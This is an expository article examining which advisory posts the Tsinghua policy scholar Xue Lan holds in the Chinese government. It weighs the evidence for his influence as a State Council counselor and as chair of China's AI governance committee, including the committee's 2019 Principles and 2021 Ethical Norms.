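# Xue Lan's advisory posts in the Chinese government

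## Who Xue Lan is and which advisory posts he has held

Xue Lan (薛澜, born 1959) is a Chinese scholar of public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He was dean of its School of Public Policy and Management (SPPM) from 2008 to 2018 and has advised the Chinese government for more than a decade. His posts include counselor of the State Council, China's cabinet, and chair of the national expert committee on the governance of artificial intelligence (the AI governance committee). He has also sat on less visible bodies that deal with science policy and university degrees.

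Holding an advisory post does not prove that a scholar gave advice in it, and neither the post nor the advice proves that he changed a policy. An official body can appoint a scholar and seldom consult him, and a policy can match his advice because others recommended the same thing.

### Career

Xue went to the State University of New York at Stony Brook in 1985 to study the management of technological systems and public administration, according to Baidu Baike's *薛瀾*, an online encyclopedia entry and therefore a weak source. He received a doctorate in engineering and public policy from Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, then taught as an assistant professor at George Washington University. He returned to China in 1996 to teach at Tsinghua, according to Schwarzman College's *薛澜*.

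He was associate dean of SPPM from 2000, then executive associate dean, and dean from 2008. Jiang Xiaojuan succeeded him at a ceremony on 15 November 2018 (Tsinghua University, *Professer Jiang XiaoJuan was appointed Dean*, 2018). By then Xue had moved to Schwarzman College, a Tsinghua college for graduate students from China and abroad, where he is still dean. He also heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG).

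His main research fields are science and technology policy, crisis management and global governance, and he has held posts related to each. Tsinghua University's *XUE Lan*, his SPPM staff page, lists a history of Chinese science and technology policy from 1978 to 2018, a May 2003 book on the crises of a country in transition, and a later book, with Zeng Guang, on the fight against H1N1 flu. He also led a study of which areas of public management research deserved priority funding under China's 13th five-year plan, which is close to the work of the degree committee he sits on. Global governance relates most directly to his United Nations roles and to AI.

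Xue has also studied policy advice. He published an article on Chinese think tanks with Zhu Xufeng in 2007, and another with Zhu and Han Wanqu in 2018 on the government's policies for promoting think tanks.

### How the Chinese government takes outside advice

Chinese officials consult outside experts through several channels, and Xue's record has traces of all the main ones.

Some experts hold a standing appointment, which gives them a title and a continuing duty to advise. The State Council's counselors are the clearest example. In August 2016 Premier Li Keqiang handed certificates to six new counselors and to four new researchers at the China Central Institute for Culture and History. Hu (2016), in *Premier calls for insightful and targeted suggestions from top advisers*, describes the institute and the Counselors' Office, which organizes the counselors' work, as think tanks of the central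 government. Li asked the counselors to follow the country's social and economic development closely and to research major issues in depth, which leaves them free to write about almost anything.

Ministries and other central bodies also set up expert committees, such as the AI governance committee. Each has a narrower subject and often a fixed term. An example outside Xue's career is the committee that advises the State Council's leading group on health care reform (a leading group coordinates several ministries). Peking University's *Two NSD Professors Enlisted for Healthcare Reform* (2019) reports that two of the university's economists, Liu Guoen and Li Ling, joined the committee for 2019 to 2022. Committee members advise on major plans and documents, research questions that the reform raises, and evaluate its progress and effects.

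Xue has also advised the government without an advisory title. On 17 January 2014, Premier Li Keqiang invited scholars, other experts and entrepreneurs to Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing, to comment on the draft Government Work Report, the premier's annual statement of policy to the legislature. Xue attended as a university dean. He told the premier in person that he favoured stronger social regulation, better market conditions for innovation, and a reform of pay in knowledge-intensive fields such as education and medicine, according to Tsinghua University's *Premier LI Keqiang Consulted with Dean XUE Lan on Government Work* (2014). There is much less evidence of what he said in several of his formal posts.

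Written internal reports are the hardest channel to follow from outside because they circulate among officials and are not normally public. The only sign of them in Xue's list of publications is a 2014 article in 改革内参 ("Reform Internal Reference"), which reviewed the first year of a new round of reforms and made suggestions. Baidu Baike, the source for the article, gives only its title. The listing suggests that Xue wrote for official readers, but it doesn't show who read the article.

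### A counselor is not a state councilor

The titles "counselor" and "state councilor" are easy to confuse in English, especially since several of Xue's biographies use the British spelling "Counsellor of the State Council". The premier appoints counselors (参事) as advisers, while state councilors (国务委员) are senior cabinet members with executive power.

State councilors and counselors also take office differently. In 2018, the premier nominated five state councilors and the national legislature endorsed them, along with the vice-premiers and ministers, according to China Daily's *China's new cabinet members endorsed*. Several also ran large parts of the government: Wang Yi was foreign minister, Wei Fenghe defense minister and Xiao Jie secretary-general of the State Council. Counselors such as Xue, who has never been a state councilor, receive a certificate from the premier, and the title does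 not put them in charge of a ministry.

### His posts in China

Schwarzman College publishes the fullest list of Xue's posts, in Chinese and English. The dated version of that page, *薛澜* (2022), is from 31 October 2022. Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026), dated 16 July 2026, gives a much shorter list.

Biographies of Xue give different English names for the same post, so a reader could count it twice. Schwarzman College lists Xue as co-convener of a "Discipline Evaluation Group" under the Academic Degrees Committee of the State Council, and Fudan lists him as convener of a "Disciplinary Appraisal Panel of the State Council", but these are the same post. Schwarzman College's version is more exact because the Chinese title includes 联合召集人 (joint convener).

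Only older or undated biographies place Xue on the National Committee for Strategic Consultation and Comprehensive Review. Tsinghua University's *Xue Lan*, written while he was still dean of SPPM, lists the post, as does the university's *XUE Lan* (2020), from April 2020. Schwarzman College's biography omits it. He may have stepped down since, but no biography gives an end date.

| Post | Appointing body | Subject | Dates as far as documented | Role |
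|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselor of the State Council (国务院参事) | Premier | Government policy in general | In post by October 2022; start date unknown | Advise |
| Chair, National Expert Committee on Next Generation AI Governance (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会主任) | Ministry of Science and Technology | AI governance | In post in October 2022 and July 2026 | Advise |
| Joint convener, public administration evaluation group (国务院学位委员会公共管理学科评议组联合召集人) | Academic Degrees Committee of the State Council | University degrees in public administration | In post in October 2022 and July 2026 | Assess |
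| Member, National Committee for Strategic Consultation and Comprehensive Review (biographies give the English name only) | Not stated in the biographies | Science and technology | In post by 2018 and in April 2020; later status unclear | Advise and assess |
| Member, standing committee of the tenth national committee, China Association for Science and Technology (中国科学技术协会第十届全国委员会常务委员会委员) | The association, by election | Scientists and engineers as a profession | Committee's term: May 2021 to July 2026 | Represent |
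| Advisory member, Gansu provincial government's decision-making advisory committee (甘肃省人民政府决策咨询委员会顾问委员) | Gansu provincial government | Provincial policy | Undated; Baidu Baike only | Advise |

The last column matters for any claim about influence. An adviser offers an opinion on what the government should do. Members of the degree group judge university programs against a standard, so they can affect universities without advising anyone on national policy. A seat in the science association differs from both because the association represents a profession.

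Xue's university jobs are not in the table because they are academic posts. Tsinghua is a public university, but a dean there runs a school or college, and the directorships of I-AIIG and of Tsinghua's China Institute for Science and Technology Policy are also academic. These jobs are relevant here because he can use the research he and his colleagues do in them when he sits on government committees.

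His United Nations roles are not Chinese state posts either. In 2016 UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon and UNESCO head Irina Bokova jointly appointed him to the council of the United Nations University, according to Tsinghua University's *Professor XUE Lan is Appointed as A Member* (2016). In July 2021 he joined the UN Committee of Experts on Public Administration, which has 24 members and meets once a year in New York. Tsinghua University's *Xue Lan has been reappointed as a member of the UN Committee* says that his current term runs from August 2025 to July 2029 and that he serves in his personal capacity, which means he does not represent the Chinese government on the committee. He has also sat on the leadership panel of the UN's Internet Governance Forum.

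### Is he still a counselor?

The counselorship appears in Xue's biographies from Schwarzman College, Caixin (*Xue Lan*, for a 2024 forum) and the University of Hong Kong (for a 2026 conference). The World Economic Forum's *Xue Lan* lists it first among his "public service appointments in China". The biographies from Fudan, SPPM and I-AIIG leave it out.

The omissions don't show that he has left, because the SPPM page and I-AIIG's *XUE Lan* may both be older than his appointment. The SPPM page looks old. Its newest publications are from 2019, and it doesn't mention the UN committee he joined in July 2021. *XUE Lan* doesn't mention the committee either, and its wording is much the same.

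Fudan's biography is recent, so its age cannot explain the omission. But it also leaves out the UN committee, on which Xue has a seat until 2029, so its list is plainly selective. Xue's byline in *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* (薛, 2026), an October 2026 article on global AI governance, is shorter still, giving only his professorship and his deanship at Schwarzman College. It omits his position as chair of the AI governance committee, although the article is about AI governance.

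The biographies that do list the post are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The Hong Kong text matches Schwarzman College's English text almost word for word, so one is probably based on the other, or both on a text that Xue's office supplies. A conference organizer who reprints a speaker's biography has not checked it with the State Council. Xue was very likely a counselor in 2022 and 2024 and may well still be one, but only a notice from the State Council or its Counselors' Office would settle either question.

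His starting date is also uncertain. The Chinese State Council's *Premier issues certificates to new counselors and researchers* (2020) names eleven new counselors who received certificates that August, and Xue is not among them. He must have joined with another group. Schwarzman College's page is dated October 2022, so he had joined by then unless the page was edited later.

### The seat in the science association

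The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST, 中国科协) is the national organization of Chinese scientists and engineers, not a ministry. Its constitution, *中国科学技术协会章程* (2021), describes it as a people's organization under the leadership of the Communist Party and a "bridge and link" between scientists and the Party and government. One of its aims is to help the Party and government make decisions scientifically, so a member may well give advice, though the seat itself is mainly representative.

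A national congress elects CAST's national committee, and a smaller standing committee is drawn from its members. The tenth congress met from 28 to 30 May 2021, with the election of new leadership on its agenda, according to *中国科协第十次全国代表大会精神传达提纲* (2021), a briefing outline. Schwarzman College's Chinese text places Xue on the standing committee of the tenth national committee. Its English text calls him a member of the standing committee without specifying the term, and the University of Hong Kong uses the same wording.

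That term is over. Gao (高, 2026) reports in *中国科协第十一次全国代表大会闭幕* that the eleventh congress elected a new national committee of 348 members on 10 July 2026. The next day, the new committee chose a standing committee of 56. China Daily's *Wang Guangqian elected chairman of CAST National Committee* (2026) and Zhang (张, 2026), in *中国科协产生新一届领导机构，王光谦当选主席*, both name only one of the 56, Yu Junqing. Zhang also lists all sixteen new vice-chairs, and Xue is not one of them.

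Xue could therefore have won a second term as an ordinary member without either report mentioning it. Fudan's biography, dated five days after the vote, lists no CAST seat, but it leaves out so much else that the omission is weak evidence. The seat listed in his biographies ended with the tenth committee in July 2026, and confirming that he is a current member would require the full list of the 56.

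## Counselor of the State Council

The counselorship has the widest remit of Xue's posts, and a counselor can raise matters directly with government leaders. There is very little public evidence of what Xue has done in the post.

### Appointment, terms and duties

The legal basis of the post is the Regulations on the Work of Government Counselors (政府参事工作条例). The State Council published them in its official gazette as Order 565, and the Fujian government's website lists them under 9 November 2009. Provincial governments also have counselors and write their own rules under the national Regulations. In December 2019, Inner Mongolia issued detailed provisional measures on the work of its counselors (*内蒙古自治区人民政府参事工作暂行办法*). It based them on Order 565 but adapted them to its own circumstances, so some details may be specific to the region.

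In Inner Mongolia, most counselors belong to no party or to one of China's minor parties, which accept the Communist Party's leadership. Experts who are Communist Party members may also serve. All counselors must support the Party's leadership, have a public reputation and high academic standing, and be healthy enough to do the work. They do not normally sit in the national legislature while serving.

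Government leaders and official bodies recommend candidates to the region's counselors' office. The office and other departments then vet them for ability, political character and honesty. The regional government approves the final list and its chairman appoints the counselors, as the premier does for the State Council.

Inner Mongolia's counselors must be between 55 and 65 when first appointed, and they may not serve past 70. A first term lasts up to five years and a renewal up to three. The State Council's counselors have the same upper age limit, according to *Top Beijing think tank The Counsellor's Office reveals the secrets*, a South China Morning Post report on an open day in 2019. The other limits probably match too, since the regional measures implement the national Regulations.

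Under Inner Mongolia's measures, counselors who work for a public institution stay on its staff and normally do not retire during their term, and their employer must provide the conditions they need for their work as counselors. If the national rules are similar, a professor at a public university such as Tsinghua could serve as a counselor without giving up the university job.

The measures give counselors the following duties:

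- to research the government's main tasks and report what the public thinks
- to monitor the government's work and offer suggestions and criticism
- to comment on draft regulations and on the draft of the government's annual work report
- to take part in united front work, the Communist Party's effort to win the support of influential people outside it
- to do other work that the government assigns

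Counselors may report directly to government leaders, ask departments for information and attend government meetings by invitation. They must keep state secrets. The office appraises them every year, and the government dismisses a counselor who fails two appraisals in a row or misses three of the office's activities in a row without a reason.

### A channel for people outside the Party

The Counselors' Office (国务院参事室) dates from the founding of the People's Republic in 1949. Mao Zedong and Premier Zhou Enlai supported it as an official way to collect the views of experts outside the Party, according to the South China Morning Post. It started in Zhongnanhai and has since moved to the former Dutch embassy. It is a government agency, shown alongside bodies such as the National Bureau of Statistics in NPC Observer's *State Council Organizational Chart* (2023).

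The office still has its united front role. When Premier Li Keqiang appointed eleven counselors in August 2020, he described the counselor system as pioneering work for the Party's united front. The State Council reported that the head of the Party's United Front Work Department attended the ceremony. In April 2025, the office's director, Gao Yu, joined the State Council's counselors in a united front study program and did field research in Fujian.

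The South China Morning Post reported that the office had 50 members in 2019 and that more than two thirds of them were not in the Communist Party. Nearly a third could still have been Party members. Xu Xianping, one of the six counselors appointed in August 2016, had been a deputy director of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, and a member of its leading Party group, Huanqiu reported.

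Xue's biographies from Schwarzman College, Caixin and Baidu Baike do not mention a party affiliation. Universities sometimes publish this information. Peking University's bulletin *北大文科工作简报* (2020), for example, describes one of its new counselors, Li Wei, as a member of the China Democratic League, a minor party, and another, Liu Yi, as having no party. Given the make-up of the office, a counselor is more likely than not to be outside the Party, but this does not establish Xue's own status.

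Wang Zhongwei, the office's director from 2015 to 2021, told visitors in 2019 that free discussion "has never been an issue" for counselors. He recalled "very heated debates" with the Ministry of Finance before the government announced detailed rules for a tax cut, though he didn't say which side won. The freedom he described covers how to carry out policy, but not whether to accept the Party's authority. Inner Mongolia's counselors must support the Party's leadership, and Beijing's municipal counselors' office follows the Party Central Committee's policies on counselors' work, according to the Beijing government's *Counselor's Office of People's Government of Beijing Municipality*.

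### How a suggestion reaches the government

The premier sets much of the agenda. In August 2020, Li asked counselors to look into employment, health care, care for the elderly and day care. At a meeting in December 2021, he asked for deeper research on managing the economy and keeping businesses going, and for suggestions on schooling and housing, according to Xinhua's *Premier calls for more contributions from counselors* (2021). It's not clear who chooses the specific questions within these broad subjects. In Inner Mongolia, the government can also assign work to counselors directly.

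Counselors then go out and gather evidence. In April 2025 alone, according to the Fujian government's website, the province's counselors studied the protection of historical heritage and new forms of consumer spending, and a team from their office went to Heilongjiang, in China's far northeast, to study how to protect grain farmers' incomes. Counselors in Beijing also consult people outside government. Xia Bin, a State Council counselor, said in 2019 that his office often talked to investment bank analysts in Hong Kong and produced quarterly reports on the economy and finance.

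The written report need not reach a single conclusion. "Our reports are meant to reflect different opinions," Wang said, adding that when counselors and the people they consult hold different views, the office records the facts about the disagreement. This may make the reports more useful to officials choosing between options. Because one report can contain several competing recommendations, a later policy is also harder to trace to a particular counselor.

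The office submits its reports to the State Council. Wang compared this with the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a much larger advisory body that also includes many people from outside the Communist Party. He said its members have to submit formal proposals to be heard and cannot report as often as the counselors do.

Finally, the government responds to the counselors' reports. Wang claimed that "our reports are considered government documents that [relevant departments] must act on". This is the office's own account of its authority, and "act on" is ambiguous. In Inner Mongolia, departments must deal with counselors' suggestions promptly and tell the counselors' office how they did so, but a department could meet that requirement by considering a suggestion and rejecting it. If the national rule is similar, Wang's claim means that departments must answer the office's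 reports but need not adopt its recommendations.

Li went further in 2020, saying that all departments should study and implement counselors' suggestions. But he was speaking at a ceremony for new counselors, so he may have said this partly to encourage them.

Shanghai's counselors produced 33 reports in 2023 and proposed 252 amendments to 15 laws and regulations, according to *Shanghai appoints 10 govt counselors* (Lin, 2024). The article does not give the number of amendments the authorities accepted.

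The Counselors' Office also leads a system for evaluating the results of the government's requests for opinions. The State Council approved the system in March 2022, with 24 departments and other units as members, according to its *External mechanism to evaluate achievements in soliciting opinions* (2022). The office does this work as an institution, and an individual counselor may have no part in it.

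### The Yangtze chemical plants

The best public example of counselors' advice is the office's 2016 review of a proposal to shut down all chemical plants near the Yangtze River. The office consulted an executive from a major German chemical company about Germany's experience. Its report recommended tighter control of the plants' waste discharges instead of a blanket ban. The government eventually adopted this approach, according to the South China Morning Post.

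The case shows that counselors can argue against a drastic proposal and offer a workable alternative. It is weaker evidence that they changed the policy. A counselor told the story at the office's first open house, which was meant to raise public awareness of the office and drew about 150 people, including ambassadors from 20 countries (Zhang, 2019, *Open house raises awareness of counselors office*). An institution naturally picks a success for such an occasion. Ministries, local governments and the chemical industry all had reasons to oppose a total shutdown, and some of them may have recommended the same alternative. Showing that the counselors' report made the difference would require the report itself, the department's reply, and drafts of the policy from before and after the report.

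The identity of the person who told the story is also uncertain. The South China Morning Post names the speaker as Wang Zhaoxing and calls him a counselor, but a Wang Zhaoxing was among the new counselors of August 2020, ten months after the open house. The newspaper may have quoted a different person with the same name or misstated his position.

The case has no known connection with Xue. In 2016 he was still dean of SPPM, and he was probably not yet a counselor.

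### When Xue was appointed

No known report of an appointment ceremony names Xue. He was not among the six counselors appointed in August 2016 or the group appointed in August 2020, and a Tsinghua biography from April 2020 lists other government posts but not this one. He had the title by October 2022, so the premier most likely appointed him between August 2020 and October 2022. The December 2021 meeting falls within that period, but Xinhua's report mentions no new counselors.

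Li Keqiang was premier throughout that period, so he almost certainly made the appointment. He already knew something of Xue's views from their meeting in January 2014.

Xue's age fits these dates. He was born in June 1959, according to Baidu Baike, so he was 61 to 63 between August 2020 and October 2022. If the national limits match Inner Mongolia's, he was eligible for a first appointment from June 2014, when he turned 55, until he turned 65 in June 2024. He must leave by June 2029, when he turns 70.

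Whether Xue is still a counselor depends more on the length of the terms. A five-year first term would have ended in August 2025 if it began in August 2020, and would last until October 2027 if it began in October 2022. He could still be in his first term if he joined after early December 2021, but would have needed a renewal to be in office today if he joined earlier. Inner Mongolia allows renewals when the government needs the counselor's work and the counselor still meets the conditions for appointment, so a renewal is possible but not automatic.

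### Xue's work as a counselor

No counselor report or proposal has been publicly linked to Xue. This is weak evidence that he wrote none, because counselors' reports are mostly internal. The public normally hears about one only if the office or a counselor chooses to talk about it.

Xue's academic articles cannot establish what he advised as a counselor. He has written about subjects a counselor might well take up, such as regulation and innovation, but he was publishing on them long before he could have held the post. An article from his time as a counselor may contain the same ideas as a report to the premier, or he may have written the report on a different subject.

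Even a published account of a success might not mention Xue's part in it. The public account of the Yangtze case gives neither the report's title nor the names of the counselors who wrote it.

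## Chair of the national expert committee on AI governance

Xue has chaired the AI governance committee since 2019. The committee publishes its main documents, while counselors' reports are mostly internal. Outsiders can therefore compare the committee's official texts with his research, but they cannot see who wrote which part of a text.

### How the committee came about

The committee is part of the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council released in 2017 and the Ministry of Science and Technology leads. Under the plan, China was to have an initial system of laws, regulations, ethical norms and policies for AI by 2025, according to MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*.

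Xue had a role in the plan before the governance committee existed. *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, lists him as one of two professors on the advisory committee, which first met on 15 November 2017. Another member, Min Wanli, said its job was to give the government professional, strategic guidance on AI, particularly on developing the industry. On 15 February 2019 the advisers attended the work conference of the office that promotes the plan.

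The ministry set up the AI governance committee the following month. Xue described its task as researching policy recommendations and identifying areas for international cooperation, according to New America's *Translation* (2019). Five of the seven members came from academic institutions: Xue, Li Renhan of Shanghai University, Huang Tiejun of Peking University, Gao Qiqi of East China University of Political Science and Law, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The other two worked in the industry the committee was writing principles for: Zhou Bowen at the online retailer JD.com and Yin Qi at Megvii, which is known for facial recognition.

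### What the chair can decide

The committee can publish principles and norms, explain them, and guide other organizations in applying them. It has no power to fine a company or withdraw a product from the market, and a ministry that wants a binding rule has to issue it through its own procedures.

The chair's personal powers are harder to establish. The committee's two main documents carry its name, and neither mentions the chair. Xue has explained both in public. A chair can usually also shape the agenda and steer discussion, but only minutes or drafts would show how far Xue did so.

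### The 2019 Governance Principles

The committee released its Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence on 17 June 2019, three months after the ministry set it up. The science minister, Wang Zhigang, had said in May that the committee was drafting them. The members also took outside advice. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and AI scientist, reportedly sent written recommendations to their first meeting. *New principles in place for future AI growth* (Zhang, 2019) mentions rounds of consultation and suggestions from the public.

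The eight principles are:

1. **Harmony and friendliness.** AI should serve human well-being, conform to human values and respect human rights.
2. **Fairness and justice.** Developers should protect the interests of the people affected and eliminate bias from data, algorithms and products.
3. **Inclusivity and sharing.** AI should be environmentally friendly, narrow the gaps between regions and help disadvantaged groups, without data or platform monopolies.
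4. **Respect for privacy.** People have a right to know and to choose what happens to their personal information, and need better ways to withdraw their permission.
5. **Security and controllability.** AI systems should become more transparent, explainable and reliable, so that people can audit and supervise them.
6. **Shared responsibility.** Developers, users and others should obey the law and accept responsibility for their part, and should tell people about possible risks.
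7. **Open collaboration.** Disciplines, organizations and countries should cooperate and work toward an international framework, with respect for each country's own approach.
8. **Agile governance.** Those who govern AI should deal with risks promptly, keep improving their methods and study the dangers of more advanced AI.

According to Technology Times, Xue said the aim was to coordinate the development of AI with its governance and to keep the technology secure, controllable and reliable. The Principles are soft law. They set out what "various parties" should do but include no deadlines, tests or penalties.

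Similar ideas were circulating in China while the committee was drafting. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released its own Beijing AI Principles on 28 May, and an industry alliance published a draft pledge on self-discipline three days later.

### The 2021 Ethical Norms

On 25 September 2021, the committee published a longer and more practical document, the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence. Its 25 articles put the Principles into more detail. According to the ministry's published text, everyone involved with AI should meet six basic requirements:

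- improve human well-being
- promote fairness and justice
- protect privacy and security
- keep AI controllable and trustworthy
- strengthen responsibility
- improve their own understanding of ethics

Controllability here means that people should be able to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction with AI at any time and stop an AI system from running. Another 18 articles contain specific requirements for managing, developing, supplying and using AI. For example, suppliers should tell users when a product contains AI and prepare for emergencies, and users should report security flaws and gaps in regulation.

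The Norms cover individuals, companies and other institutions. They also cover government, because "managing" AI includes making strategies, regulations and technical standards, allocating resources and supervising others. Under one article, those who manage AI should define the limits of their power and respect people's privacy, freedom and dignity. Advisory committees rarely address the officials they advise in this way, though the committee cannot make them comply.

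The Norms took effect on publication, and the committee is responsible for interpreting them. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), an English translation, notes that they do not specify a method of enforcement or mention any punishment. Some articles repeat existing legal duties, such as the ban on using AI for illegal activities. A company that breaches one of these could still be penalized under the relevant law.

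The committee released the Norms at the Zhongguancun Forum, a large technology conference in Beijing. Xue explained the reasons for the Norms in an interview with Schwarzman College (苏世民书院). He argued that if people ignore the small problems of a new technology, these can build up until the whole of society opposes it and its development stalls. He chose the forum because it would publicize the Norms most widely. He expected them to give companies a clear standard and government departments a useful guide, and compared innovation and governance to two wheels that move AI forward together.

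### Can the agile governance principle be traced to Xue?

The eighth principle is the most likely example of an idea that moved from Xue's research into an official document. In 2019, Xue and Zhao published an article in the journal *Chinese Public Administration* (中国行政管理) with the English title "Toward agile governance: The pattern of emerging industry development and regulation".

The article appeared in the journal's eighth issue of the year, about two months after the Principles, so the dates do not show that it came first. Academic articles usually take months to write and review, so Xue was probably working on the idea while the committee was drafting the Principles. But he could also have developed the article partly from the committee's discussions.

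The World Economic Forum used the term "agile governance" earlier than either. It announced a global initiative on agile governance in January 2018 (World Economic Forum, 2018) and published a white paper, *Agile Governance* (2018), on 24 April, almost 14 months before the Principles. In *Changing Mindsets to Realize the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development*, Mergenthaler, Landale and Guthrie quote the Forum's definition, which begins "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable policy-making".

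Xue gave his fullest definitions of agile governance much later. In June 2026 he told the podcast host Kaiser Kuo that it requires a change of mindset, according to Kuo's transcript in *Agile Governance*. He said regulators normally review all the evidence and try to leave no gaps, but by the time they finish, AI has changed. They therefore have to act fast and accept that a rule will be incomplete. They should also stop treating companies as enemies in a game of cat and mouse. He had given the same two elements in Washington that April, along with a third, which was that regulators should avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may work, unless there is a clear danger to the public interest.

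| Date | Text | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | World Economic Forum white paper | Adaptive, human-centered, inclusive and sustainable policymaking |
| June 2019 | Principles, no. 8 | Prompt action on risks, better management, research on more advanced AI |
| August 2019 | Xue and Zhao's article | Agile governance as a way to regulate emerging industries |
| September 2021 | Norms, article 5 | Continuous improvement of governance, realism, no rush for quick results |
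| April and June 2026 | Xue's explanations | Fast but incomplete rules, cooperation with companies, light penalties |

The Principles only partly match Xue's definition. Both involve acting early and improving continually. In the Chinese text of the eighth principle, the committee (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会, 2019) calls for risks to be found and resolved 及时 ("promptly"). New America's translation omits that word, so the principle looks less like Xue's idea in English than in Chinese. But the eighth principle doesn't mention accepting incomplete rules or preferring light penalties, and cooperation between government and companies comes under the seventh principle, on open collaboration.

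The Norms are even further from his later definition of agile governance as moving fast and filling the holes later. Article 5, titled "promote agile governance", warns managers against being unrealistic or rushing for quick results.

Other members could also have contributed parts of the principle. Its last sentence, on the risks of more advanced AI, fits Zeng Yi's interests at least as well as it fits Xue's work on industrial regulation. Zeng is now the founding director of a Center for Long-term AI. The Beijing AI Principles, published three weeks earlier, also covered long-term planning.

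The most likely explanation is that the term was already in international use and that Xue, who was working on it, helped bring it into the Principles. The World Economic Forum's white paper shows that he did not coin the term, but he could have taken it from the Forum and adapted it to China. A draft of the Principles with his comments, or the date he and Zhao submitted their article, would make the case much stronger. Even then, the evidence would show his influence only on a document by a committee he chaired, and showing influence on a binding regulation would require separate evidence.

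### The binding rules came from elsewhere

China's first detailed and binding AI rules came from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. Sheehan (2024) examines the origins of two of them in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment. The rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, let users switch off personalized recommendations and require some companies to register their algorithms with the government. The rules on "deep synthesis", or AI-generated content, took effect in January 2023 and require labels on such content. The CAC added rules on generative AI in July 2023.

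Sheehan divides Chinese AI policymaking into four layers: real-world conditions, the ideology of Xi Jinping and the Party, a "world of ideas", and the bureaucracy. He places Xue and the AI governance committee in the world of ideas, with other academics, think tanks and advisers. The bureaucracy drafts and finalizes the rules. This supports the view that the committee's role is advisory, though Sheehan thinks the world of ideas is often the most consequential layer.

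Sheehan's evidence also shows that a rule's origins can be traced convincingly to specific events and documents. The algorithm rules began with the Party's alarm at Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm decided what people read. Advisers who worked on the rules told Sheehan that a magazine exposé in September 2020 was the reason for the protections for delivery workers. The term "deep synthesis" came from a report by the technology company Tencent, which wanted a more neutral word than "deepfakes", but Sheehan could not establish how the term got from there into the CAC's draft. The evidence for the eighth principle has a similar gap, and it includes no drafter's account like the one for the delivery worker protections.

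The CAC also had its own technical advisers. In early 2019, around the time the ministry set up Xue's committee, the CAC asked an industry alliance to create a group on AI and online content. It may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation, so Xue or his colleagues could have been among them, but that would be a different role from chairing the committee.

The Norms are an unlikely source for the draft rules on recommendation algorithms, which the CAC published on 27 August 2021, four weeks before the Norms came out. Some of the Norms do resemble the CAC's rules. Both, for instance, let people opt out of an automated service.

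The CAC's working method matches Xue's ideas more closely. According to Sheehan, Chinese regulators often rush out a rule, see how it works and then issue another to correct it. In 2019, for example, the CAC issued rules covering deepfakes within about three months of the launch of a popular face-swapping app, and later replaced them with more thorough ones. This closely resembles the first element of agile governance. However, the CAC may have arrived at this method through habit and public pressure, and Xue may have been describing an existing practice as much as recommending a new one. The CAC was also tougher on companies between 2020 and 2022, which does not fit his advice on cooperation and light penalties.

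### The committee since 2023

It is not clear how often the committee has met, or what it has advised on, since the government reorganized the science ministry in 2023. It still existed on paper after that. BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, which includes a post that began in 2024, lists Zeng Yi's membership as "2019-" and still places the committee under the ministry. Xue's biographies from 2026 call him its chair.

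According to Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*, China's National Science and Technology Ethics Committee also has a sub-committee on AI, and Zeng sits on both that sub-committee and Xue's committee.

On 2 April 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other departments issued trial measures on ethics reviews of AI, which b2fxxx's *Chinese Government on AI Ethics* (2026) includes in machine translation. Unlike the Norms, the measures create review procedures. An earlier draft generally required follow-up reviews of approved projects at least once a year and emergency reviews within 72 hours, according to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET* (2026). The measures could continue the committee's work, since the Norms invited institutions to write more specific rules, but a shared subject is weak evidence of that.

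### Xue's public arguments, 2024 to 2026

Xue set out five problems in regulating AI on 24 March 2024 at the China Development Forum, an annual conference hosted by the State Council's Development Research Center. The forum's official summary lists them as follows:

- AI develops faster than laws can.
- Companies do not know what worries the government most, and the government does not know what risks the technology may bring.
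- Misusing AI is cheap, while preventing misuse is expensive.
- Many international bodies want a role in governing AI, and their work overlaps or conflicts.
- Rivalry between China and the United States makes cooperation difficult.

According to the summary, Xue added that prevention costs far more than the harm AI might do. He probably meant that preventing misuse costs far more than committing it, because the literal claim would be an argument for doing less about AI risks, and he went on to recommend more safety research. He also called for agile governance, self-regulation by companies, stronger global governance and cooperation with the United States.

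Xue spoke bluntly about the weaknesses of Chinese AI in a speech on 1 April 2024, which Geopolitechs (2024) reported in English. He said that China had more than 130 large language models, but that many were repackaged foreign open-source models or combinations of several such models. He also said that American breakthroughs had widened the gap with China, and he criticized China's low-quality data and short-sighted investors.

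By March 2026 he had turned to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. At that year's China Development Forum he cited an assessment that found security problems in 36.8% of 3,984 add-on "skills" for OpenClaw, a popular agent tool. According to the session summary, he argued that regulators should pay attention to how agents behave as well as to the content they produce. He wanted technical limits on what an agent can access, monitoring throughout its work, and clear rules on the responsibilities of users and platforms.

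On 30 April 2026, Xue spoke on Capitol Hill at a meeting that Senator Bernie Sanders convened on the existential risks of AI. The other speakers were Zeng Yi, Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Xue and Zeng, the two speakers from China, both belonged to the AI governance committee. I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) has a transcript of Xue's answers. He called international efforts fragmented and not effective enough, and blamed uncertainty about the risks, the speed of the technology and geopolitics. He rejected the idea of a race between the United States and China, and suggested that they work together on safety standards, emergency protocols and access to AI for poorer countries.

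Sanders also asked what China was doing about the risks. Xue described a system built up in layers, starting with governance principles, followed by basic laws on data and cybersecurity, rules for particular technologies, and voluntary commitments from companies. This order does not quite match the chronology, since the Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, two years before his committee's Principles. He conceded that the system "still has weaknesses and problems".

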